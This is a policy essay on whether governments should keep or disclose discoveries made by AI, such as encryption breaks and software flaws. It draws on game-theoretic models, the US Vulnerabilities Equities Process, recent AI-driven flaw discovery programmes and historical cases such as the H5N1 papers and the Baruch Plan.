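A rival that suspects a hoard of discoveries but can't measure it may plan for the worst. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. When American officials discovered the mistake in 1961, the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, according to *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu,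 Park and Trager, 2023). Khrushchev's bluff, meant to make him look strong, helped bring about an American arsenal of over 1,000 missiles by 1965.

### When a secret is about to expire

Suppose a secret is worth v a year to its holder, perhaps because it lets a spy agency read a rival's messages. If the holder can lose it by any route at a constant rate of h per year, it lasts 1/h years on average, so the expected value of keeping it is:

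v/h

Raising h from 0.1 to 2 shortens the secret's average life from ten years to six months and reduces the value of keeping it from 10v to 0.5v.

Now suppose the holder could instead use the secret in a surprise attack, which would bring a net benefit of U but leave the secret worthless. The holder gains more by attacking immediately if U is greater than v/h. If U is 3v, the holder gains more by keeping the long-lived secret and using the short-lived one. So if AI shortens how long secrets last, governments will have more reason to use them early.

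This calculation assumes that the attack would be worth the same today as later and that the holder doesn't discount the future. With a discount rate of 10% a year, keeping the secret is worth v/(h + 0.1), or 5v and about 0.48v in the two cases. The difference is smaller, but the conclusion is the same.

Other changes can reverse this effect. U is the attacker's gain minus its losses from retaliation, and it is almost certainly negative for an attack that would start a war between nuclear powers. Even if its advantage will be short-lived, a state has no reason to launch an attack that would leave it worse off. The pressure to act is much stronger for sabotage that the attacker can deny.

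The holder could also publish the secret so that its own side can fix the same weakness. If publishing is worth 0.8v and attacking is worth less, the holder should publish when h = 2 but keep the secret when h = 0.1. A short secrecy lifetime can therefore favour either disclosure or attack.

A government that expects a steady supply of useful discoveries has less reason to start a war before its current secrets lose their value. But it also loses less by using up any one secret, so it may be more willing to use them in small attacks.

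*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) develops a fuller version of this calculation for computer attacks. It defines an attack's persistence as the chance that it will still work next year if unused, and its stealth as the chance that it will still work after being used. An h of 0.1 corresponds to persistence of about 90%, and an h of 2 to about 14%.

In their main example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, using an attack halves its chance of surviving the year, and the discount factor is 0.9. If an unused attack has a 14% chance of surviving the year, the attacker should strike immediately, however low the stakes, but if that chance is 90%, the attacker should wait for stakes of at least 3.

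Axelrod and Iliev also consider a case where the rarest crises matter far more than ordinary ones, with stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Under their formula, an attacker whose flaw has 90% persistence should then wait for stakes of 16 or 32, while one whose flaw has 14% persistence should still strike immediately. They conclude that when more people search for flaws, each secret flaw becomes less persistent and its holder is likely to use it sooner.

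Stuxnet, a computer worm, temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant. It relied on four previously unknown flaws, so it could have stopped working at any time, but its designers had hidden it well enough to avoid detection for 17 months. The stakes were also high. The model predicts early use under these conditions, and Stuxnet was apparently used early.

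Governments evidently don't always wait to use an advantage, even when waiting would serve them better. In 2010, China supplied 97% of the world's exports of rare earths, metals used in electronics, and could probably have kept that power for years. Instead, it cut off exports to make Japan release the captain of a fishing boat, and other countries then invested in mines elsewhere.

Paulson and Griffin argue in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* that some of the quantities in Axelrod and Iliev's model are hard to measure. The model has only one attacker, but when both sides may hold expiring secrets, each also has to worry that the other will strike first.

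Fearon shows that if attacking first gives a large enough advantage, no peaceful deal can last, because each side would do better by attacking. In the earlier example, where a war costs the two countries 20 in total, this would happen if A's chance of winning were more than 20 percentage points higher when A struck first than when B did. Fearon thinks such cases are rare, and he doesn't find leaders reasoning this way even in July 1914. More often, he thinks, first-strike advantages reduce the number of deals that both sides would keep, which makes other disputes harder to settle.

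### Codes, submarines and biological weapons

Nuclear powers deter one another largely through second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A country that feared losing it might use its weapons while it still could.

Most codebreaking doesn't threaten a rival's second-strike capability. It may make war less likely, because a government that reads its rival's messages is less likely to misjudge the rival's intentions. But better information can also make a government more willing to fight, as it did in Japan in 1904.

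An attack that stopped launch orders from reaching nuclear forces would be far more dangerous. According to East German intelligence sources cited by Green and Long, an American programme in the early 1980s called CANOPY WING aimed to interfere with Soviet military command systems, including those for nuclear weapons. The United States didn't tell the Soviets about the weaknesses in these systems, which they could have fixed fairly easily and may have fixed in the mid-1980s.

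The encryption weaknesses that AI companies found in 2026 probably pose less of a threat to nuclear command, because armed forces can distribute keys without public-key methods. But little is publicly known about how each nuclear power protects its launch orders.

A secret way of finding submarines or mobile missiles would be the most direct threat to a country's second strike, because those weapons survive by being hard to find. But an attacker would have to find nearly all of them at once. If a country had ten missile submarines at sea and the attacker had an independent 95% chance of destroying each, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one survived to retaliate. The attacker would also have had no way to rehearse the whole attack.

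Fearon makes a similar argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He thinks artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most important tasks, won't give any country a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces, or a perfect defence against them. The attack would be too complex and impossible to test realistically. The defender could also use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect important computers from networks.

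Countries have adapted to better submarine hunting before. Holmes describes how the Soviet Union responded to improved Western methods by moving its missile submarines to waters near home, where aircraft and surface ships could protect them. Longer-range missiles made this possible. But that change took years, and a country can't adapt to a method it doesn't know about.

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government could attack first because it thinks a rival's AI can find every submarine, even if the AI may be nowhere near able to do so. According to ScienceBlog's *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability*, an earlier RAND paper reached the related conclusion that AI could upend nuclear deterrence by 2040, mainly by encouraging people to take catastrophic risks. Fearon's argument is convincing for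 a well-prepared nuclear power, but less reassuring for a country with a small arsenal, few submarines or poor intelligence about its rival.

Biological and chemical discoveries pose much less of a threat to a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, because a disease or poison can't reliably disable missiles and submarines before they launch. But keeping them secret creates other dangers. A state can't deter attacks with a secret biological weapon without admitting that it has broken an international ban, and outsiders may mistake secret research on defences for a weapons programme. Fearon worries more that AI will let small groups make such weapons than that it will start a war between great powers. Publishing these discoveries could therefore do more harm than hoarding them.

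### Do rivals take fewer risks when they know who is ahead?

Secrecy also affects how carefully countries develop a new technology. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

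Enmity, e, measures how much each team hates to lose. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Rivals | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
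|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter rivals, skill matters a lot (e = 1, μ = 3) | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Milder rivals, skill matters little (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The race is safest when neither team knows how capable either of them is. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risks, so a risky team usually wins only if both are weak. When both teams know both capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever the other team is close behind. This makes openness twice as dangerous as private information for the bitter rivals in the table, though openness is safer for the milder ones.

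In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race between two states and add luck. A setting called decisiveness, m, controls how much a small lead matters. At m = 0, each state has an equal chance of winning, whatever its lead. At m = 6, a state that leads by 0.1 after allowing for its spending on safety wins about 65% of the time.

Openness has two opposite effects in the model. States that learn they are far apart in the race compete less, while those that learn they are close cut corners to win. Overall, public information is riskier than private information only when races are highly decisive. In the main comparison, the switch comes at a decisiveness of m = 6.

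They use Sputnik to illustrate the danger of openness. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet launch in October 1957 showed how far the Soviets had come. He then sped it up, and an American satellite was in orbit four months later. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without provoking a race, although the United States was suspicious enough to stop selling it nuclear fuel.

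The size of the gap between rivals can matter as much as what they know about it. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in another race model, from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a larger gap increases the risk when rivals are bitter but reduces it when they are friendlier.

These models are useful for thinking about openness, but they estimate the chance of a disaster from the technology, not the chance of war. They also treat openness as only revealing who is ahead, but the country that is behind can use a published discovery to catch up. This could create the kind of close race that is dangerous in these models if the two countries were far apart, though it might remove the prize they were racing for if they were already close.

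### Sabotage between rivals

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything. They expected countries to threaten to sabotage such projects and called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

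*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate. A country might start by launching cyberattacks or corrupting a rival's models and, in an extreme case, destroy the rival's data centres or chip supply. The threat of sabotage alone might deter countries from provocative projects.

Countries can respond to a rival's progress only if they can see it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that seeing it is harder than the deterrence proposal assumes. Hoarding discoveries makes it harder still, because satellite photographs show a rival's data centres but not the proofs and attack methods inside them. A country might therefore fail to notice a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

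Sabotage works badly against discoveries that already exist. Bombing a data centre may stop the next discovery, but it won't destroy a proof that someone has copied elsewhere. A government that fears a rival's hoard of discoveries therefore has a reason to act early, when it knows least about what the rival can do.

Another problem, according to Mueller, is that the victim of a cyberattack or an act of sabotage may not know who carried it out, which makes it hard to deter attacks by threatening to retaliate. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also doubts that the threat of sabotage would produce a stable balance.

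Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that countries are likely to consider sabotage anyway, and that the right stabilising measures could turn that impulse into deterrence. This is a fair point about motives, but deterrence would still depend on each side knowing what the other was doing.

Other researchers want to reduce the temptation to attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) think the main danger is the belief that whoever reaches AGI first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They recommend making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. A country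 that could survive being second would have less reason to fear a rival's secret discoveries.

### When secrecy helps to keep the peace

Sarah Kreps, who also contributed to the RAND and Pennsylvania collection, thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which countries don't know how advanced their rivals' AI is. She argues that a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees, because competition is already pushing companies to cut corners on safety. Kreps is probably right that uncertainty causes miscalculation, but removing it would make things worse in some cases.

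Uncertainty can deter an attack. In the bargaining example, B makes the generous offer once it thinks A probably has a secret advantage, whether A has one or not. A country with no hoard can therefore benefit from a rival's suspicions. But this works only while the suspicion is strong, and the rival may build more weapons instead of making concessions, as in the missile scare.

In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken writes that concealing a capability can delay a rival's response, while revealing part of it can lead the rival to waste money on the wrong defences. Either tactic may help a country compete, but it does little for stability if the rival responds by planning for the worst.

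Disclosure can also start a race or speed one up, as the bombing of Hiroshima did in the Soviet Union. If a country announced that AI had found a way to track submarines, several others might look for one too, even if the announcement left out the method.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the risk of harm from true information an information hazard. Instructions for making a deadly virus are an obvious example, because publishing them would help every would-be attacker and might do little for defenders. Armstrong and colleagues argue that knowing who is ahead in a race can also be an information hazard, but they warn that keeping that information secret can make it harder for rivals to build the trust they need for an agreement.

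## Who decides inside a government whether to disclose?

The best public model for these decisions is the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which agencies that want to exploit a secret software flaw argue with agencies that want it fixed. The process suits flaws that the government itself finds and a company can fix. But AI discoveries often belong to a private company, may have no simple fix, and can arrive hundreds at a time.

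### From submission to decision

The government wrote the first VEP charter in 2010 and kept the process secret until 2014. That year Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about the Heartbleed flaw for two years. The intelligence director's office denied it and revealed the process to show that the government would have disclosed such a serious flaw. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* reports that the agencies covered by the charter didn't follow it between 2010 and 2013. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, said the NSA was reviewing the flaws it knew about, but the results weren't reaching the White House.

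An agency that finds a flaw sends a description to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing or keeping it. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, and they have five days to say whether the decision would affect their work. If they can't agree, a review board votes. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.

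When the board decides to disclose a flaw, the agency that found it has seven business days to tell the software's maker. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it must review that decision every year, or within one business day if the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting the flaw.

The board can also pick something in between. It can warn only selected organisations, limit how agencies use the flaw, or alert the maker by "indirect means", which the charter doesn't explain.

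The charter that the Trump administration published in November 2017 puts ten bodies on the board: the CIA, the intelligence director's office, the White House budget office, and the departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Energy and Commerce. They are supposed to consider how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage an attacker could do, and whether users would install a fix. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value to intelligence and police agencies, and whether those agencies could get the same information another way. They also consider how companies and allies would react if they learned that the government had known about the flaw.

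The charter doesn't say how much weight each of these should carry. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to judge the risk from flaws in its own software, because it can't tell how many medical devices or banking machines contain the faulty code.

Agencies can exempt a flaw from the board's review if they bought it under a non-disclosure agreement or if a foreign government shared it under a formal understanding. They must report these exemptions to the board's chair. A seller will want a non-disclosure agreement if it plans to sell the same flaw to others. Exempting a flaw that several customers have bought is strange, since more people already know about it.

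### How many flaws the government keeps

In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. Makers had already fixed some of the rest, and the agency kept others secret for national security reasons. A former White House official pointed out in the Lincoln Daily News that the NSA hadn't said when it disclosed the flaws, and thought it reasonable to assume that the agency had used many of them for spying first.

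A percentage also does not show how many flaws an agency holds. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, tried to estimate the number from interviews, public documents and budgets. According to Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016), he concluded that the NSA was probably holding dozens, whereas most of his audience had guessed hundreds.

The first official count of disclosures came out around the end of the Biden administration, in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. It reports 39 disclosures in fiscal 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws the board had kept secret in an earlier year. No figures for later years appear to be public.

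The page doesn't include the number of flaws kept. If the board disclosed 90% of new submissions, and those disclosures were the 29, it considered about 32 and kept three. At three a year, it would take more than three years to accumulate the 10 older flaws that the board released in 2023. Either the board released flaws it had kept over several years all at once, or it had been keeping more than 10% of submissions. Neither figure covers exempt flaws.

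It would help to know why the board released those 10. If other people had begun to exploit them, that would be some of the best available evidence on how quickly rivals rediscover a government's secrets.

### Does the board favour the spies?

Healey's *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* defended the VEP as a good process for a critical function. Officials make a similar case. When the 2017 charter came out, FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quoted one as saying, "We have given up some really exquisite capabilities". Healey and Daniel recall in *After the Flood* (2026) that even the NSA's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the makers.

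The best-known case against the NSA's judgement is EternalBlue, an attack on Microsoft Windows. Former officials told the Washington Post that the agency had used it for more than five years. It warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the attack, and Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April, and in May the WannaCry worm used it to lock computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. An earlier warning would have given those hospitals more time to install the fix, although the agency could reasonably reply that they hadn't installed it in the two months they had.

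Critics say the VEP's membership favours intelligence agencies, and Soghoian describes the scales as "tilted". The intelligence and police agencies hold only four of the ten seats (the CIA, the intelligence director's office, Defense and Justice), so their advantage probably comes from knowing more. They find most of the flaws, they can say exactly what they would lose by disclosing one, and the NSA handles the paperwork. The Commerce Department can only guess at the harm to millions of businesses that don't know the flaw exists. Nobody from outside the government sits on the board to represent those businesses.

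An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of government surveillance, told Zero Day that the public doesn't know how often "offensive agencies" outvote defensive ones. Publishing that figure would settle the argument without revealing any specific flaw.

The process is also easy to change, since Congress has written only the reporting duties into law. Healey told Zero Day that a president can use the process to "set the dial" between attack and defence, and could make secrecy the default.

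### A weakness with no vendor

If the NSA's own AI found a fast way to break RSA, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) would probably cover it. Title 50 of the U.S. Code defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in an information system or its components, and RSA is a component of millions of systems. The VEP's 2017 charter also requires agencies to report flaws in any NSA-approved encryption to the NSA, which then submits them, so the agency with the most to gain from secrecy would often write the first description of the problem.

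But the seven-day deadline would make little sense, because RSA has no maker that could quietly write a fix. NIST could withdraw its approval of RSA, but the announcement would alert attackers years before everyone had switched to a replacement.

The board's options between full disclosure and full secrecy are more useful. It could tell the public which method to replace and by when, while keeping the attack secret. The agencies' warnings in December 2026 were a vaguer version of this. A better rule would require the board to decide separately whether to reveal that a weakness exists, which systems it affects, and how the attack works, with a date for each.

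### A result that a company holds

The VEP reviews flaws that the government, its contractors or its foreign partners find. If OpenAI or Anthropic finds a flaw in research it funds itself, no agency has to submit it for review until the company tells the government about it.

It is unclear whether the board would review flaws that AI companies report in confidence. The 2017 charter exempts flaws that outside researchers report with the aim of quick disclosure, so that the board can't withhold a flaw whose finder wants it fixed. But AI companies now report some findings on the understanding that everyone will keep them secret for a while. The White House order of June 2026 invites these companies to give the government early access to models under nondisclosure terms. If an agency treated findings from that access like flaws bought under a non-disclosure agreement, it could argue that they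 were exempt too.

There is no public record of any agency doing this. The government could remove the doubt by stating that the VEP applies to every unfixed weakness an agency knows about, however the agency learned of it.

### Hundreds of findings a month

In 2026 AI began to find software flaws faster than companies could fix them. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave its Mythos model to selected organisations that make widely used software, so they could fix their products before attackers had similar tools. Renee Dudley and Doris Burke of ProPublica viewed a recording of a Microsoft meeting about the project in May. In an article that Techdirt republished, they report that Mythos had found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, in April alone, and that a manager described "a mad dash" to catch up.

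The 231 serious flaws found in one product in one month are about six times as many as the VEP disclosed in all of fiscal 2023. If a government AI found 300 a month, the board would have to make about 14 decisions every working day, and its ten members would together have to send the secretariat about 140 responses a day. Keeping just 10% of the flaws secret would add 360 secrets a year, each needing an annual review. The members would have to approve most recommendations without reading them or let software decide.

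Healey and Daniel argue that the large number of flaws found by AI requires changes to the VEP. So far the government has put more effort into a separate body for flaws it wants fixed. The June order required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps defend American networks. The clearinghouse would find and check flaws and coordinate repairs. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle.

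The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* describes how the clearinghouse is meant to work. Companies and agencies send in flaws, many of them found with models such as Mythos. Staff remove duplicates and check that the flaws are real, then government and industry engineers decide what to fix first. At launch, the administrators were still building a way to share the details with those who need them without leaks. The administration also hadn't said which agency would run daily operations or how it would protect the data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

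Gold Eagle can't make anyone fix a flaw. Moussouris's firm, Luta Security, compared a clearinghouse without the capacity to handle its reports to "an organism without a digestive system". *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) quotes experts who thought the government's promises were overblown but said the project could help organisations decide what to fix first. CISA tells people in its guidance to keep reporting ordinary flaws through the older system, according to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, by the law firm Wiley.

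A more basic problem is that a spy agency would want the clearinghouse's list of serious, unfixed flaws. The June order gives the NSA a consulting role there but doesn't mention the VEP or specify whether the agency may use what it learns before a fix is ready. Companies have good reason to ask for a written ban on such use, and the government to grant one, because a single suspicion of misuse could stop companies from reporting flaws.

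Software maintainers are keeping fewer secrets. *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that Daniel Stenberg's team at curl now handles reports of low- and medium-severity flaws on an open list, where anyone can comment on whether a flaw is real and how severe it is. *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) argues that confidentiality matters much less when attackers can use their own model to find the same flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, has long given makers 90 days before it publishes. It will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*).

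Shorter deadlines make sense for flaws that AI finds easily. They could backfire for a company like Microsoft that already can't keep up, because attackers would get the details of whatever it hadn't fixed.

### The cryptography review of the early 1980s

The NSA has previously tried to get an early look at other people's discoveries. After Diffie, Hellman and the MIT group published their work on public-key cryptography, an NSA employee warned a publisher that publishing such papers might break export law. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and withdrew it after protests.

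The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then asked universities to discuss a compromise. The American Council on Education, which represents them, set up a study group in 1980 that included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's top lawyer. In February 1981 the group proposed that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. If the author objected, a committee of five would give an opinion. The NSA would choose two of its members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from a list the council supplied.

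The author still made the final decision and could ignore both the agency and the committee. Davida dissented anyway, because he thought any such review would harm research and that the NSA hadn't shown a need for it.

The group took about a year to agree on the scheme, which faded during the 1980s. Open cryptography flourished in those years, and the review is not known to have kept any major result out of print. The NSA may have seen little that worried it, or researchers with worrying results may not have submitted them.

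One rule that the NSA reportedly proposed to AI companies in 2026 would give it a first look at significant codebreaking results, which closely resembles the 1981 scheme. A tenured professor could refuse in 1981 with little risk, but an AI company that needs the government's goodwill may not feel free to, so a modern version would need the independent committee more than the original did.

### The H5N1 papers

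In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin. The US National Institutes of Health funded both. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people.

The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of mostly outside scientists, to review the papers. In advice made public on December 20, 2011, the panel unanimously recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the main conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. Health officials and researchers with a good reason could receive those details privately.

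This compromise failed because nobody had a way to carry it out. The government would have had to decide quickly who in the world qualified, and officials found that export rules and freedom of information law made selective sharing very difficult. In February 2012 experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

The American panel met again in late March to consider revised versions of the papers and new evidence, including that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets than many had assumed. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. The Dutch government, which had insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to publish, granted one in April. Kawaoka's paper appeared in *Nature* on May 2 and Fouchier's in *Science* in late June.

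The panel only gave advice. The journals and authors decided, under pressure from the governments that paid for the research or controlled its export. The dispute delayed publication until about four months after the panel's first recommendation for one paper and about six months for the other. Both papers included their methods.

The review either failed to contain dangerous methods or delayed safe, useful research and drew the world's attention to it. The panel also started too late, because Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in September 2011. A government that wants the option of partial disclosure for AI discoveries should decide in advance who may see the withheld parts, and under what law.

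Encryption is an easier case in one respect, because a bank can replace a broken cipher without knowing how the attack works, while a hospital preparing for a new flu strain might need to know the exact mutations.

### A default of disclosure

The US government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) already has a default of disclosing software flaws. Its charter says that disclosure is in the national interest in the "vast majority of cases", unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, summed up the resulting policy as "it depends".

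A default of disclosure changes decisions only if the agency that wants secrecy must make its case in writing and loses when it can't. When there are hundreds of findings a month, the default should also keep harmless results, such as a theorem about prime numbers, from going to a ten-agency board for a vote. The board could then spend its time on working attacks and discoveries that might threaten another country's nuclear forces.

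The case against a strong default of disclosure is that an agency can end secrecy later but can't take back an attack it has published by mistake. That justifies a short period of secrecy while someone checks, but not an open-ended one.

### An expiry date

An annual review is too slow for secrets that last only months. If a secret lasts six months on average and the risk of losing it is constant, it has an 86% chance of being gone before its first review. Software flaws that AI can find easily should probably come up for review every month or so.

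An automatic expiry date is stronger than a review, because secrecy ends unless someone acts to extend it. The Pentagon's task force favoured a five-year limit in 1970, and Project Zero's deadlines work on the same principle. But no single period would suit every AI discovery. For a weakness in encryption, it makes more sense to tie the date to when the affected systems are replaced, with a final limit so that slow owners can't delay disclosure forever. There might be no safe date to disclose a design for a biological weapon.

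### Outsiders and civilian agencies

Outside experts can challenge an agency's claim that a discovery is useful or that nobody else will find it. The H5N1 panel did this in public, as did the Cryptography Incident Review Group with Anthropic's lattice results. To review a classified discovery, experts would need clearances, which can stop independent critics from saying publicly what they know. The terms of their access should let them publish a conclusion, such as "we agree that this method should stay secret until 2028", and state how many dissented.

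Putting a civilian agency in charge would help with the NSA's conflict of interest, though perhaps less than it seems. NIST is a civilian agency, but it depends on the NSA's expertise. In 2006 it approved a random number generator that the NSA had helped to write, and it withdrew the design in 2014 after leaked documents suggested the NSA had built in a weakness. A civilian decision-maker would need its own mathematicians and AI models, or it would mostly be approving the NSA's advice.

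In Britain, GCHQ, which both breaks and protects codes, decides for itself whether to disclose a flaw, but its defensive arm chairs the senior panels, and an independent commissioner who has been a senior judge reviews how the process works. This adds outside scrutiny without requiring another agency to know every secret. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, which gives the state an early look at flaws it may want to use.

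### Congress and whistleblowers

American law requires a classified annual report to the congressional intelligence committees on how many security flaws the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) reviewed, disclosed and exempted. A public appendix must give the number disclosed and the number known to have been fixed. The law sets no penalty for failing to comply. Appendices should be public going back to 2018, but Zero Day found only the one for 2023, a single page that says the intelligence agencies don't collect figures on fixes.

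Congress could also ask for the number of flaws kept secret, their average age and the split of votes. This would carry little risk, because a foreign spy could learn almost nothing from these figures about where to look. For AI discoveries, a count of results that companies had withheld at the government's request would also be useful, since the present law covers only vulnerabilities that go through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process or that agencies exempt from it.

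Reports depend on agencies counting honestly, so employees need a safe way to object. Intelligence staff and contractors can already take an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general, but the law excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". An analyst who thinks the NSA is wrong to hide a weakness in hospital software might well be excluded, unless the agency had broken a rule. Researchers at an AI company that has agreed to keep a finding secret may not qualify to use this channel.

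Congress could fix both problems by letting anyone who lawfully knows about a hidden discovery ask an inspector with a security clearance to check whether the board has reviewed it. The inspector wouldn't have to decide whether secrecy was wise, and no details would need to become public.

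## Could states verify or reward disclosure by one another?

Domestic rules bind only the country that adopts them, and a government may not want to publish its AI discoveries while a rival keeps its own secret. An international agreement could help, but no inspection can show that a state has no secret discoveries. Inspectors could, for example, check what a known computing site is working on, and a state can use cryptography to prove that it holds a particular result. The most realistic agreements are probably narrow, with each side either gaining from publishing or having a fair chance of catching the other if it cheats.

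### The problem with inspecting knowledge

If inspectors searched a state's laboratories and found no undisclosed results, that would be weak evidence that the state had none. Inspectors can count missiles because missiles are large and their factories are hard to hide, but a proof or an attack on a cipher fits on a memory card. A government could let inspectors search all its laboratories and still keep a copy of its best result somewhere else.

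Thorough inspection can also harm the country that allows it. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that an arms agreement needs monitoring that reveals enough to prove compliance but not so much that it endangers the inspected country. Often no level of monitoring does both. In one of their cases, Iraq in the 1990s, American intelligence used UN weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, which gave him a reason to obstruct inspectors even where he had no weapons to hide.

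The problem is worse for discoveries than for physical weapons such as missiles, because an inspector can acquire a discovery just by reading it. Anyone who reads an attack on a cipher, for example, then knows the attack. Inspectors might also learn about flaws that a country had found in its own systems but hadn't finished fixing.

### The plans of 1946

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written in early 1946 by American advisers including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspection alone would fail to control atomic energy. A plant that makes fuel for power stations does much the same work as one that makes material for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge how a government intended to use the plant.

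The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Any such plant run by a state would then be a violation, whatever the state claimed it was for. The authority would also do its own research so that its staff would recognise new ways of making a bomb.

The plan depended on a physical bottleneck, because nobody could build a bomb without uranium. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, but a much weaker bottleneck. Many of the mathematical results that OpenAI published in October 2026 took only a few hours of ordinary computing.

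Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations that June, adding punishments that no country could veto. The United States would keep its bombs and release its knowledge in stages as the controls took effect. The Soviet Union wanted governments to ban and destroy the bombs first. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the plan couldn't work without the Soviet Union.

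In their negotiations over atomic weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to go first, and a treaty on AI discoveries would have the same problem. The country with the better AI would have more to reveal and would want proof of the other's honesty before it revealed anything. The American offer of information was probably worth less than American negotiators thought, because Klaus Fuchs had already given Moscow the design of the plutonium bomb. A government that offers to disclose a discovery likewise can't be sure that its rival doesn't already have it.

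### The hidden Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, bans the development and possession of germ weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme, largely through Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian research. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

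In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a weapons accident but couldn't prove it. The best evidence came ten years later from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992.

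By then, British and American experts had visited several Biopreparat sites. They saw equipment that made little sense for vaccine research, including a chamber for testing explosions, but their hosts offered innocent explanations. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to allow visits to one another's non-military biological sites, with sampling and interviews. Visits to military sites were supposed to follow.

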